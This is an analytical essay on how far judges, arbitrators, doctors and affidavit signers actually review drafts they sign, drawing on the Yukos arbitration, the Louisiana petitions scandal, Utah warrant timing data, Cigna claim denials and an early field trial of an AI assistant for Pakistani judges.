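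Some Supreme Court justices have acted as if their clerks' opinions mattered. Antonin Scalia often hired a liberal "counter-clerk", apparently because he valued the disagreement. Anthony Kennedy at times let a group of prominent conservative lawyers and judges screen his applicants. According to Mascini and Holvast, research on the Court has found that clerks have more influence on justices who share their politics, which suggests that justices filter out advice they distrust. They can do this because each has only a few clerks and fairly few important cases. We can't apply this finding to courts where staff lawyers process thousands of routine filings, such as the Louisiana appeals court whose judges left a whole class of petitions to an employee.

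### Hours

Arbitrators don't publish a long series of individual votes, but their bills can help show who did the work. In July 2014, three arbitrators in The Hague ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. They found that Russia had used tax demands to bankrupt the company so that it could acquire its assets and eliminate its chairman, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, as a political opponent. Russia asked the Dutch courts to set the awards aside, arguing among other things that the arbitrators' assistant had done their work.

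The assistant was Martin Valasek, a lawyer at the Montreal firm where the tribunal's chairman, Yves Fortier, then practised. Fortier introduced him in 2005 as someone the parties could contact when Fortier was travelling. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administered the case, separately provided a secretary and other staff, who billed 5,232 hours. Russia reasoned that Valasek could have had little administrative work left, so he must have spent his time on the substance of the dispute.

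| Person | Hours to the end of 2008 | Hours from 2009 | Total fees |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Martin Valasek, assistant | 381 | 2,625 | €970,562 |
| Yves Fortier, chairman | 491 | 1,592 | €1,732,937 |
| Charles Poncet, arbitrator | 349 | 1,540 | €1,513,880 |
| Stephen Schwebel, arbitrator | 565 | 1,853 | €2,011,092 |

The table leaves out the hours of the arbitrator Poncet replaced. The period from 2009 includes the hearing on the merits and the drafting of the final awards. In that period Valasek billed 65 percent more hours than the chairman, 70 percent more than Poncet and 42 percent more than Schwebel.

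These figures are good evidence that Valasek did much more than answer the telephone. Global Arbitration News' *A Discussion of the Yukos Case* says they would not be surprising if he had researched the law, reviewed the parties' submissions, attended deliberations and drafted parts of the awards. It adds that Russia did not object after seeing the figures for the first period, when Valasek had already worked a substantial 381 hours.

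Comparing the assistant's hours with the arbitrators' hours gives only weak evidence about who decided, because an assistant's work takes no time away from the arbitrators. If Valasek had worked only 1,000 hours, the ratio would have looked better for the arbitrators, but they would not have read any more than they did. A tribunal whose members each spent ten hours on a huge case would be much more suspect, even if its assistant had spent only five. The test should be whether the arbitrators had enough time for the case. In Yukos they plainly did, since even Poncet billed 1,540 hours from 2009 onwards, which is more than 38 forty-hour weeks.

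Russia asked for a breakdown of what Valasek had done. The Permanent Court of Arbitration consulted the tribunal and refused, to protect the confidentiality of the deliberations. Russia took the refusal as an admission that Valasek had taken part in them. But a tribunal might refuse simply because a detailed timesheet would reveal which issues the arbitrators had found difficult and when they had discussed them.

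### Style

Russia then hired two linguists, Carole Chaski and Walter Daelemans, to find out who had written the awards by comparing the text with earlier writings by Valasek and the arbitrators. Puertas and Álvarez report in *The Yukos Appeal Decision on the Role of Arbitral Tribunal's Secretaries* that both linguists were more than 95 percent certain that Valasek had written a large part of the chapters on preliminary objections, liability and the amount of damages. Chaski put Valasek's share at 60 to 70 percent or more, and Daelemans put it at 41 percent or more. Both figures are minimums, so they are compatible, but they leave a wide range.

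Their method, stylometry, relies on habits that writers rarely notice. Someone writing about a racehorse has to use the word "horse" but can choose more freely between "which" and "that". An analyst therefore counts common words that have little to do with the subject, such as "the", "but", "if" and "would". After measuring how often a known author uses each word and how much this varies from text to text, the analyst checks whether a disputed text falls within the usual range.

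Bodwin, Rosenthal and Yoon (2012), in *A Statistical Approach to Judicial Authorship*, had an unusual chance to test such methods against known authorship. Frank Easterbrook, an American federal appeals judge, writes his own opinions but lets each of his clerks draft one, typically near the end of the clerk's year. He agreed that, once the researchers had made their guesses, he would tell them which opinions his clerks had drafted. They analysed 1,630 opinions published under his name from 1984 onwards. As a check, they added one opinion by another judge of the same court for each of 26 years and tried to pick out these "imposters".

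One of their measures used 63 common words. For each word, they took its share of the text in a given opinion, x, and compared it with the average share, μ, and the usual spread, σ. Their ranking comes to the same thing as adding up this quantity over all 63 words:

((x − μ) / σ)²

Suppose "which" normally makes up 0.6 percent of the judge's words, with a spread of 0.1 percentage points. If it makes up 0.9 percent of an opinion, it is three times the spread above the average, so it adds three squared, or nine, to that opinion's total. The opinions with the highest totals are the least typical of the judge.

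A second measure counted fairly rare words, but only those that appeared in more than five opinions, so that an opinion wouldn't be flagged just for its subject, such as stallions and foals. It flagged 8 of the 26 imposters and 63 of the 1,630 opinions issued under Easterbrook's name. Imposters were much more likely to be flagged, but there were so few of them that 63 of the 71 flagged opinions were Easterbrook's. Anyone searching a large body of judgments for a few ghostwritten ones would have the same problem.

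The researchers also measured punctuation and how the 100 most common words varied together, then combined all four measures into one score. By this score, the imposter was the least typical opinion of the year in 8 of 26 years. Imposters averaged the 26th percentile, where 50 is chance and lower numbers mean the method worked better. The clerks' drafts averaged the 45th percentile, barely better than chance. When the researchers retrained the score on half of the clerks' drafts, the average for the other half improved only from 45 to 40, which could be luck.

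The clerks were hard to detect for reasons that have little to do with who decided those cases. They had worked with Easterbrook for months and wanted to sound like him, and he edited their drafts. A good imitation that he barely edited could look much like a poor one that he rewrote. Bodwin and colleagues could not tell the two apart because they could not see how heavily he had edited each draft.

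This test doesn't refute Russia's experts. They had the easier task of choosing among four known people, with samples of each person's writing, while the Easterbrook study looked for anything unusual in one judge's output. But it does show how far imitation and editing can hide a drafter. Also, if junior lawyers helped to write the earlier texts that the arbitrators had signed, the experts' samples would not contain only the arbitrators' own writing.

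Stylometry is more informative about habits across many judgments than about a single text. Mascini and Holvast describe earlier research that compared two American justices. Clerks' personal styles were easier to detect in the opinions of the justice who gave them wide freedom than in those of the justice who directed the drafting closely. Other researchers have found that the style of justices' opinions has become more varied over the decades as the number of clerks has grown. Both findings suggest that closer supervision makes a judge's work more uniform, at least on average.

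Mascini and Holvast studied 4,642 Dutch judgments and found that more experienced clerks use less standard wording. They used software to turn each judgment into a list of numbers, based on which words it contained and which words appeared around them. They then used these lists to measure how similar each judgment was to the same clerk's other judgments. The effect of experience was small. Even together with all the other factors, such as the type of court and the number of judges, it explained only about 10 percent of the variation in standardisation.

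The Dutch study can't show how much the judges contributed, because nobody knows how many changes they made to the drafts. Mascini and Holvast call this process a "black box". They also had only the published judgments, which made up 5.9 percent of that year's administrative cases and included relatively few routine ones. Judges are probably most tempted to sign without much thought in routine cases, so the study has relatively few of the cases that matter most here.

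At the World Trade Organization (WTO), small panels rule on trade disputes between governments with help from the organisation's permanent staff, the Secretariat. Joost Pauwelyn and Krzysztof Pelc used text analysis to study these rulings in *Who Writes the Rulings of the World Trade Organization?* (2019), and concluded that the staff influenced the wording more than the panelists did. The staff also prepare papers on the issues for the panelists and attend their discussions. These tasks are better grounds for concern than the style of the rulings, because someone who frames the issues before the panel discusses them can influence the result without writing any of the final text.

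Who wrote a decision is weak evidence of who made it, because careful and careless judges both use drafters. In the Dutch administrative courts, for example, nearly all judges sign clerks' drafts, so we can infer almost nothing about whether a judge checked a particular judgment from the fact that a clerk drafted it. A judge could also write every word and still adopt the clerk's suggested conclusion without questioning it.

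### The arbitrator's personal duty

Arbitrators have a stronger reason than judges to do the work themselves, because the parties choose them, or agree on how to choose them, and pay for their individual experience and time. If an arbitrator passes the decision to someone else, the parties get a decision-maker they did not choose. Lawyers call an arbitrator's mandate *intuitu personae*, meaning that it depends on the person.

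Živković's *The Challenge of the Yukos Award* describes an unusually clear breach in *Sacheri v. Robotto*, which the Italian Supreme Court decided in 1989. The arbitrators had no legal training and said they could decide only technical questions about construction, so they hired a lawyer to write the award. The court held that they had delegated the decision, because they could neither have reached it themselves nor "critically examine" the lawyer's draft. Experienced lawyers could have received the same draft and still decided the case, because they would have been able to check it.

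Usually nobody admits so much. In the English case *P v Q* (2017), a tribunal chairman wrote an email asking his secretary for a reaction to a letter from one of the parties, but sent the email to that party's lawyers by mistake. The judge, Andrew Popplewell, held that asking for a secretary's views did not in itself show that the chairman had failed to decide for himself. According to Puertas and Álvarez, Popplewell gave weight to the chairman's being an experienced judge who was used to hearing suggestions from junior assistants without giving way to them. This is a sensible presumption about judges in general, but it is not evidence of what this chairman did with the answers he got.

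The London Court of International Arbitration, which administered that case, later wrote the duty into its rules. Article 14.8 of the 2020 version allows a tribunal to use a secretary but forbids it to delegate its decision-making under any circumstances. The tribunal must supervise the secretary, and the parties must approve the secretary, so they at least know who is helping. But a tribunal can appear to comply and still leave the decision to its secretary, because nobody outside the tribunal sees how it supervises the work.

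Drafting is more disputed. A 2014 guide from Young ICCA, a network for younger arbitration practitioners, says that arbitrators must not delegate any part of their personal mandate, but lets secretaries draft "appropriate parts of the award". Yet Global Arbitration News reports that in a survey by the same group, 67 percent of respondents rejected the idea that a secretary should prepare the first draft of an award. Some scholars would also forbid secretaries to draft the substantive parts. Puertas and Álvarez describe one such proposal, by Michael Polkinghorne and Charles Rosenberg, which would let a secretary draft the less important parts only if the tribunal gave detailed guidance beforehand and scrutinised the result.

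A ban on secretaries drafting awards is easier to enforce than a ban on arbitrators delegating the decision, because drafting leaves evidence in computer files and writing style. It would also force arbitrators to work through their reasoning in writing. But it would prohibit much harmless help, and it would not cover a secretary who writes no part of the award but supplies the memorandum that all of it is based on.

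### How the Yukos complaint ended

The Hague District Court set the awards aside in 2016 for a different reason. The arbitration was based on a treaty that Russia had signed but never ratified, and the court held that Russia had not validly agreed to arbitrate. The Hague Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in February 2020, so it had to deal with the complaint about Valasek.

The appeal judges assumed that Valasek had contributed substantially to the three chapters, without deciding whether Chaski or Daelemans had the better estimate. They held that Russia still had not shown that he made the decisions. In the judges' words, as quoted by Puertas and Álvarez, the linguists could establish who wrote a text, but not whether he did so "on his own authority" or on someone else's instructions. The judges also rejected the argument based on Valasek's hours, because organising the material in such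 an enormous case was difficult and slow.

Russia had proposed a distinction between memoranda, which an assistant could perhaps write, and the decisive parts of the award, which the arbitrators had to write themselves. The judges saw no reason for this distinction. The arbitrators could use either kind of text if they checked it "for correctness and completeness" and took responsibility for it. Russia had not argued that the arbitrators accepted Valasek's drafts indiscriminately. The arbitrators should have told the parties more about what Valasek was doing, but the judges did not consider this failure serious enough to undo the awards.

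The judges were right to distinguish writing from deciding and to emphasize checking, but they left it unclear how anyone could prove that the arbitrators had not checked. Russia had offered to examine Valasek as a witness about his hours and his contribution to the decision-making. The judges refused because they were already assuming that he had drafted the text, so they needed no further proof of that. But his testimony might also have shown whether the arbitrators gave him instructions, changed his conclusions or sent his drafts back. The judges ruled against Russia for lack of evidence about the decision-making without hearing the person who, apart from the arbitrators, knew most about it.

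Russia took the case to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands. In an opinion for the court, Advocate General Vlas (2021) found no generally accepted rule against secretaries drafting the substance of an award. He accepted that a tribunal would breach its duty if it "blindly adopted" a secretary's text, and that the arbitrators' signatures alone did not prove that they had done the work themselves. He said the appeal judges were free to interpret Russia's offer of a witness narrowly. He acknowledged that a breach is never easy to prove, but thought this justified because the accusation is so serious.

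His last argument is better suited to protecting awards than to finding out what happened. Courts have good reasons to protect awards, since parties choose arbitration partly to get a final result, and a loser with $50 billion at stake will challenge anything it can. But because the standard of proof is high and deliberations are secret, a failed challenge is not evidence that the arbitrators checked the draft. Puertas and Álvarez, who regard the appeal ruling as sound, suggest that tribunals should give the parties a general description of what their secretaries do, without revealing the deliberations.

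In November 2021 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2021) dismissed the complaint about the assistant with only abbreviated reasoning, so the appeal judgment remains the main Dutch ruling on the question. It sent Russia's separate allegation of fraud in the arbitration to judges in Amsterdam, who rejected it in 2024. In October 2025 the Supreme Court dismissed Russia's final appeal, calling this "a definitive end" to the litigation over the awards (AP, 2025). By then the debt exceeded $65 billion with interest, according to The Jerusalem Post.

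Russia still hasn't paid, and the shareholders are trying to collect the money abroad. In March 2026, London's High Court upheld their right to enforce the awards in England, according to Kommersant's *Английский суд признал решение Гаагского арбитража по делу ЮКОСа* (2026). Russia has also been fighting enforcement in the English Court of Appeal, which ordered it to put up nearly £1 million as security, according to Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*. Valasek's role no longer threatens the awards in the Netherlands, although no court has established exactly what that role was.

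### Copying

It is easier to show that a passage was copied than to identify its writer by style, because anyone can compare the two texts. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a judgment in favour of a boy who had suffered brain damage at birth. The trial judge had taken 321 of its 368 paragraphs, or 87 percent, almost word for word from the written arguments of the boy's lawyers. An appeal court had ordered a new trial.

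The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that judges are presumed to have integrity and be impartial, and that copying alone does not rebut this presumption. The hospital and its staff had to show that a reasonable person who knew all the circumstances would conclude that the judge had not thought about the issues independently. They could not, partly because the judge had rejected some of the boy's important arguments. The Supreme Court then examined the judgment on its merits and found that only one of the doctors was liable. The trial judge had therefore made serious mistakes about the law and evidence, but a judge who had thought hard about the case could also have made them.

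The United States Supreme Court had taken a similar view in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985). A trial judge had decided, in a short memorandum with reasons, that a North Carolina city rejected Phyllis Anderson for a job because she was a woman. The judge then asked her lawyer to draft detailed findings. The city had a chance to object to the draft, and the judge's final version differed considerably from it. The Supreme Court did not say what share of the findings was copied. It criticised judges who adopt the winner's text wholesale, but held that even findings copied word for word are the judge's own, and that an appeal court may overturn them only if they are clearly wrong.

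The memorandum is better evidence of judgment than any comparison of the texts, because it recorded the conclusion and the main reasons before the lawyer's draft existed. The changes are also evidence, since a judge can't sensibly reorganise and correct detailed findings without reading them. If the judge had asked both sides for drafts and signed one unchanged, the same amount of copied text would have been more worrying.

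In the Singapore case *DJP v DJO*, there was less copying, but it led to the opposite result. Three arbitrators had to decide whether a contractor on an Indian railway project was entitled to more money after the government raised minimum wages. Their chairman had also presided, with different colleagues, over two related arbitrations about other contracts. At least 212 of the award's 451 paragraphs, or 47 percent, came from the awards in those cases. A judge of the Singapore International Commercial Court set the award aside in 2024, and the Court of Appeal upheld this ruling in 2025.

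The award attributed arguments to the parties that they had not made in this arbitration and quoted terms from the wrong contract. It also relied on Indian arbitration law, although the arbitration was legally based in Singapore. The Court of Appeal held that a fair-minded observer would reasonably suspect that the tribunal had prejudged the case. The court was also concerned that the chairman had drawn on material from the other cases that the parties in this one could not address and the other two arbitrators did not have.

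The share of copied text matters less than whether the text fits the case being decided. Courts set aside an arbitration award with 47 percent copied text but upheld a Canadian trial judgment with 87 percent. The trial judge had copied arguments written for that case, and the opposing lawyers had been able to answer them. The arbitrators had reused text about other disputes without removing what didn't apply.

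Normally nobody knows whether a reviewer would have approved a materially wrong draft. Text that doesn't fit the case is strong evidence because it comes close to testing this directly. When an award relies on the wrong contract, the arbitrators have signed a materially wrong draft even though the file showed the error. The Australian judges in Chetcuti's case reasoned in much the same way from the false sentence that the minister had left in his record of decision.

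Even so, a leftover such as the wrong name in a heading may only show that someone proofread badly. The evidence is stronger if the error affects the reasoning, if there are several errors, and if a reader who knew the file could hardly have missed them. It is also stronger against a person who signs alone than against any one member of a panel, because outsiders can't tell which of three arbitrators read which parts. In *DJP v DJO* none of the three corrected the text, but only the chairman could have recognised where it came from.

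The absence of such errors proves much less. In routine work a standard paragraph may fit hundreds of cases, so a judge can sign it unread without leaving a trace. A drafter who writes every text afresh, whether a diligent clerk or an AI system, also leaves no stray paragraphs from other cases. If that drafter overlooks an important document, the judgment may still be coherent and original, and someone would have to check the case file to find the omission, because comparing texts would not reveal it.

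## What did it look like when officials stopped reading what they signed?

A state appeals court in Louisiana handed prisoners' petitions to an employee, who rejected them, and the judges signed the rejections without reading anything. One unread decision can look exactly like a careful one, but several thousand form a pattern, which the prisoners saw for years before they learned the reason for it.

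### The Louisiana petitions

Louisiana's Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal, in the New Orleans suburb of Gretna, hears cases from four parishes, the state's equivalent of counties. Prisoners who have lost their first appeal can still petition the court, for example to present new evidence or argue that their trial lawyer failed them. They no longer have a right to a free lawyer, so most write the petitions themselves. State law requires three judges to review each one.

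The judges changed this at a monthly meeting in February 1994. According to the investigative news outlet ProPublica, the change takes up two sentences of the minutes, between a debate about the computer system and a discussion about renting a copier. Panels of three judges would see prisoners' own petitions only if they were "special or unusual", and one judge, Edward Dufresne, would oversee the rest. His longtime clerk said the court got hundreds of these petitions and that choosing a panel for each was cumbersome. Yet the court had the lightest caseload of the state's five appeals courts. It had reported 235 such petitions the previous year, compared with 1,031 at the court covering New Orleans.

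The work went to Jerrold Peterson, the staff director. He wrote 15 stock rulings, most of them one or two sentences long and vague enough to suit almost any claim, and his assistant pasted them into the court's orders. A couple were labeled "grant", but they did little more than let a prisoner see the trial transcript. None of the 15 would have given a prisoner a new trial, even if Peterson had found the petition convincing.

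Each ruling still needed three judges' names. Former staff told ProPublica that Dufresne set up a committee of three judges who agreed to let their names be used, and that he replaced members as they retired. A prisoner's petition to the United States Supreme Court, *Louie M. Schexnayder, Jr. v. Darrel Vannoy, Warden* (Schexnayder, 2019), quotes Peterson as writing that a judge signed each ruling "without so much as a glance at the application", and that the other two judges never knew the prisoner had filed one.

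According to its records, the court disposed of at least 5,000 petitions this way over 12 years. By 1999 it charged $300 per petition, six times the usual fee, and the parish that had convicted the prisoner generally paid. ProPublica puts the total fees at $1.7 million or more, while Schexnayder's petition gives $75,000. At $300 each, $75,000 would cover only 250 petitions, so ProPublica's figure fits the volume much better.

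Inmates who worked as unofficial lawyers in the library of Angola, the state's maximum-security prison, noticed that the Fifth Circuit issued denials within days, while other appeals courts took months. The rulings were identical except for the names and dates, and the court granted almost no one relief. Nathan Brown, who was serving 25 years for attempted aggravated rape, spent months on his petition. The court rejected it a week later in a single sentence that addressed none of his arguments.

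These signs were harder to explain together than separately, since judges who had read thousands of different complaints would occasionally have answered one specifically. Each sign alone had a possible innocent explanation. Five thousand petitions in 12 years is fewer than two per working day, so a diligent court could have read them and replied quickly. Honest courts also use stock phrases, and Louisiana's supreme court rejected one of Schexnayder's petitions without giving reasons either. Judges everywhere turn down most petitions that prisoners write themselves, because many have no merit.

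A prisoner normally saw only his own rulings, and the library was one of the few places where many prisoners' rulings came together. Inside the courthouse, however, "everyone knew about it," a former clerk told ProPublica.

In May 2007 the judges moved to dismiss Peterson for trying to sway a case in favour of a defendant whose lawyer, Karla Baker, he had been involved with. Two days later he killed himself. He had written about the petitions to the judges, to the commission that investigates judicial misconduct, and to the main New Orleans newspaper, which reported his death without mentioning the letter. A few months later the court went back to panels of three without telling the prisoners whose petitions it had already rejected. They found out because Baker took Peterson's list of rulings and the 1994 minutes to Angola. None of the judges faced discipline.

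### Was the employee right anyway?

After they found out, 299 prisoners asked Louisiana's supreme court for help, and another 155 later did the same. The court sent all 454 cases back to the Fifth Circuit, to panels of judges whose names had not appeared on Peterson's rulings. Over three years, the panels found about a dozen procedural mistakes and otherwise upheld the denials. The Marshall Project's *His Appeal in Louisiana Was a Sham Proceeding* reports that no petitioner won any relief.

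If the panels were right, most of the results under Peterson's system were correct. The judges had still given up their judgment, because his stock rulings would have rejected a strong petition as readily as a weak one.

There are also good reasons to doubt the panels. Their members worked alongside the judges who had signed, and finding serious errors would have strengthened the case for disciplining those colleagues and exposed their own court to lawsuits. According to Schexnayder's petition, two of the five judges who were to form the panels had been his trial judge and his prosecutor, although neither sat on the panel for his case. John Weimer, a state supreme court justice, wanted judges from elsewhere to do the work. A colleague objected that hiring retired judges would cost about $200,000, which comes to $669 for each of the first 299 prisoners. When the United States Supreme Court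 declined to hear Schexnayder's case in 2019, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in *Louie M. Schexnayder, Jr. v. Darrel Vannoy, Warden* that the second review "raises serious due process concerns".

ProPublica cites research estimating that at least 1 percent of people in prison for violent offences are there wrongly. If 1 in 100 petitioners deserved relief, there would be roughly a 1 percent chance that nobody in a group of 454 did. If 1 in 200 deserved it, the chance would be about 10 percent. The true rate is unknown, and an innocent prisoner may have no valid legal claim, so the result is suspicious but doesn't prove that the panels covered anything up.

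Brown had complained that his lawyer never insisted on a DNA test. The judges who looked at his petition the second time held that this was "within the scope of trial strategy". Tests on the victim's dress later identified another man as the attacker, and Brown went free in 2014 after almost 17 years. The judges had ruled on his lawyer's performance, not on his guilt, so the exoneration does not prove that they got the law wrong. Still, the petition had pointed to the kind of test that eventually cleared him, and nobody at the court acted on it in either round.

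ProPublica counts at least five people whose claims the court denied in those years and who were later exonerated. The Marshall Project counts at least eight, and Schexnayder's petition names nine. Many of the nine had lawyers, so their cases may not all have gone through Peterson. Five is the safest figure for the petitions that did, but it probably undercounts innocent petitioners, because prisoners seldom clear their names without outside help, and an innocence organisation had taken on four of the five.

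### Search warrants in Utah

Nobody in Louisiana recorded how long the judges spent on a petition, but Utah's electronic warrant system records how long judges spend on each warrant request. A police officer who wants to search a house or a phone fills in an affidavit, a sworn statement explaining why evidence of a crime is probably there. The judge on duty gets an alert, and the system measures the time from when the judge opens the file to when the judge approves or refuses the request.

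De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, analysed 33,465 warrant applications that nearly 120 judges handled between March 2017 and January 2020. Half of the reviews took 3 minutes and 3 seconds or less, and more than one in ten took no more than a minute. These times are upper limits, because they include correcting the warrant and clicking through the screens. Judges approved 93 percent of applications at the first attempt and 98 percent in the end, excluding those that officers withdrew.

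The median approved affidavit had 979 words, which an average adult reads in about four minutes. Judges probably read faster, and they can skip the standard passages and the officer's description of his own qualifications. The facts alone had a median length of 465 words, which takes two minutes to read. A typical review therefore left time for a quick look at the essential part. The researchers conclude that judges skimmed or only partly read at least half of the affidavits they approved.

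The fastest approvals are harder to defend. Excluding drink-driving cases and resubmissions, judges approved 1,863 applications within a minute, and those affidavits were about as long as the rest. In one of the 40 that the researchers read, an officer used nearly 2,700 words to justify entering at night without knocking. The judge approved the application in 46 seconds, which would require reading about 3,500 words a minute to finish it. Another judge took 39 seconds over a garbled application and issued a warrant to seize "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector". The warrant did not identify the phone's owner, so on paper it covered anyone's. That omission is the same kind of evidence as the wrong contract terms in the Singapore arbitration award.

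The judges did still scrutinise some applications, though. They spent a median of almost seven minutes on those they refused, more than twice as long as on those they approved, although part of that time went into giving a reason. Some judges approved nearly every application, while others approved fewer than 80 percent. In one district the slowest judges took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. The court did not assign applications at random, so differences between cases may explain some of this variation. But several police officers told the researchers that they had often held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty.

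The Utah Judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the study had inaccuracies and problems with its methods. The study acknowledges that it had no measure of how many applications deserved approval. The refused applications were also unavailable, because the state agencies the researchers asked had not kept them.

The measured length of a review depends on when timing starts. Techdirt's *Disrupting The Fourth Amendment* (2018) quoted an earlier report that found only two dozen of more than 8,400 Utah warrants were approved within a minute. The times in that report seem to start when the officer applied, whereas de Figueiredo and colleagues started timing when the judge opened the file. By the first measure, an application that waited an hour in a queue and then got 30 seconds of attention would appear to have been reviewed for more than an hour.

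### Insurance claims and foreclosures

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna's software checked whether the test or treatment on a claim was one the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the software sent the claim to a company doctor as a denial.

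In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 of them, about 40 hours' work at that pace. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. Each month the company sent its doctors a spreadsheet showing how many of these cases they had handled.

Someone at Cigna exercised medical judgment in deciding which tests belonged with which illnesses, but the doctor's signature added nothing to that judgment. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He defended the system as a cheap way to turn down claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

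Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after the company refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. The vague wording of the denial letter made him suspect that nobody had taken much care. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, but an independent reviewer overturned it. One case cannot show how often the list was wrong, and Cigna will not learn that from appeals if 95 percent of patients never file one.

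Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment and affects only who pays, since patients have already had the treatment. The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna members had sued the company in California, alleging that it broke a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review.

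The mortgage industry had a similar scandal in 2010. Lenders that wanted to repossess a house often had to give the court an affidavit in which an employee swore to the details of the debt from personal knowledge. Jeffrey Stephan, who signed these affidavits for the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified to a Maine homeowner's lawyer that he signed about 10,000 documents a month without checking the facts himself. That would leave about a minute for each, even if he did no other work. GMAC then suspended evictions in 23 states. As a witness, Stephan had no decision to give up, but courts relied on his oath as if someone had checked the debt, and the affidavit would have read the same if the figures had been wrong.

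### The outward signs

In the table, "drafts refused" means how often signers rejected the documents they were given to sign, so a Louisiana judge who signed a drafted denial counts as having accepted the draft.

| Case | Volume | Time per item | Drafts refused | Wording | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana petitions, 1994–2007 | At least 5,000 | Ruling within days; judges read nothing | None known | 15 stock rulings | Prisoners, then the staff director |
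| Utah warrants, 2017–2020 | 33,465 | Median 3 min 3 s | 7% at first, 2% in the end | About half of affidavits closely matched another | Reporters, then researchers |
| Cigna denials, 2022 | Over 300,000 in two months | Average 1.2 s | None reported | Vague, in the one letter described | A patient, former staff and reporters |
| GMAC affidavits, 2010 | About 10,000 a month | About a minute at most | None reported | Standard forms | A homeowner's lawyer |

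Taken together, the cases suggest what an outsider or an auditor should look for:

- Decisions come back faster than anyone could read the file, or much faster than from similar offices.
- Long and complicated files take hardly more time than short ones.
- The text would fit almost any case and ignores the arguments in this one.
- The signer almost never refuses or changes a draft.
- Obvious mistakes survive, like the missing owner in the iPhone warrant.
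- Reviewers with similar work differ widely in how fast they go and how much they refuse.
- The reviewer has no practical way to refuse, or managers count only the number of cases cleared.

A mistake left in a signed decision is the strongest of these signs, while a low refusal rate is weak evidence on its own. Most of the signs appear only when someone compares many decisions, which a person who receives a single letter cannot do. Being a doctor gave Van Terheyden an advantage over most recipients.

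### When most items are easy

Quick approval is sometimes right. Police need only show probable cause, which is a low standard, and officers learn what judges expect. De Figueiredo and colleagues read 231 approved applications chosen at random and found serious weaknesses in only a few. Judges who scrutinized every application at length would waste most of that time, and they have other urgent work during the same shifts.

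This defence assumes that reviewers can tell hard files from easy ones and slow down for the hard ones. The evidence from Utah is mixed. Drink-driving applications, which barely differ from one another, took a median of just under two minutes. Leaving them out raises the median for approvals by only 21 seconds, so they do not explain the general speed. Across all approvals, the length of the affidavit barely correlated with the time spent (0.07, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), although files that judges left open for hours make that figure less reliable. After allowing for the judge, the type of case and other factors, the researchers found that every 600 extra words added about a minute. Judges apparently did spend more time on longer affidavits, but they went through the extra text at skimming speed.

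The approvals that took a minute or less are a better test. Those affidavits were not notably shorter or more repetitive than the others, as they should have been if judges had reserved their quickest approvals for easy files. Length and repetition are only rough guides to difficulty, so some of these files may have been easy in ways the researchers did not measure.

The share of easy items can also change. Tech Policy Press argues that applying for a warrant used to take enough time and effort to discourage weak requests, and that electronic systems have removed this barrier. Applications in Utah rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 42 a day in early 2020, though the growth of digital evidence probably explains part of the increase. Judges were already quick before the software arrived. A 1985 study of 84 warrant proceedings, which de Figueiredo and colleagues cite, found a median of 2 minutes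 and 12 seconds. Judges may therefore be giving the same few minutes to weaker requests, but nobody has measured whether the requests have changed in this way. If even 1 percent of the approvals in the Utah study were wrong, judges authorised about 300 unjustified searches.

The defence fails at Cigna because a doctor who never opens a file cannot pick out the doubtful denials. It fails in Louisiana for the same reason. The judges there had planned for hard cases with a 1994 rule that reserved panels of three for any "special or unusual" petition, but someone had to read the petitions to find those. Peterson wrote in 2007 that no judge had reviewed any of the petitions for about ten years.

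## What happens when judges and arbitrators work from AI drafts?

Stock rulings helped expose the Louisiana court, but a court whose AI system wrote new text for every case would not leave that evidence. Many judges already use AI tools. The Law Reporters' *Majority of US Federal Judges Now Use Artificial Intelligence, Study Shows* (2026) describes a random-sample survey by Northwestern University researchers in which 60 percent of American federal judges said they used at least one AI tool in their work, though few used one daily.

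### A trial with 1,559 judges

The first large field experiment on judges using AI took place in Pakistan, where a trial judge decides more than a hundred cases a month with little help in research or drafting. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, worked with the national judicial academy to build an assistant called JudgeGPT. They randomly divided 1,559 volunteers, about half of the country's trial judges, into three groups: 1,197 got the tool and a course on how to use it, 180 got the tool and a general course on law and technology, and 182 took only the general course.

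JudgeGPT is a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, now several generations old. When a judge types a question, the system searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, picks the ten best-matching passages, and gives them to the model along with the question. The answer cites these passages in footnotes, which the judge can open. The targeted course was six 90-minute evening lectures with exercises, and judges were repeatedly told to check answers against the sources.

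Districts where more judges had taken the course resolved more cases. At the median share, a fifth of a district's judges, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 percent of the average district's total. The appeal rate fell by less than 1 percent from an average of about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases.

The researchers got the 6.3 percent by comparing districts that had many of the first 487 trained judges with districts that had few. They could not compare the three groups directly because Pakistan publishes court records only for whole districts, and the latest figures available covered 2024, before two of the groups had started. Random assignment determined which volunteers trained first, not how many judges volunteered in each district.

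The estimate is also surprisingly large. In an average district of about 20 judges, four trained judges would have to account for the 1,848 extra cases, or nearly nine a week each. But trained judges sent the tool about five prompts a week over the first 40 weeks. The summary statistics also list a district whose share of trained judges is 48, although a share cannot exceed 1. The tool may well have saved time, but another study should confirm how much before a court plans around it.

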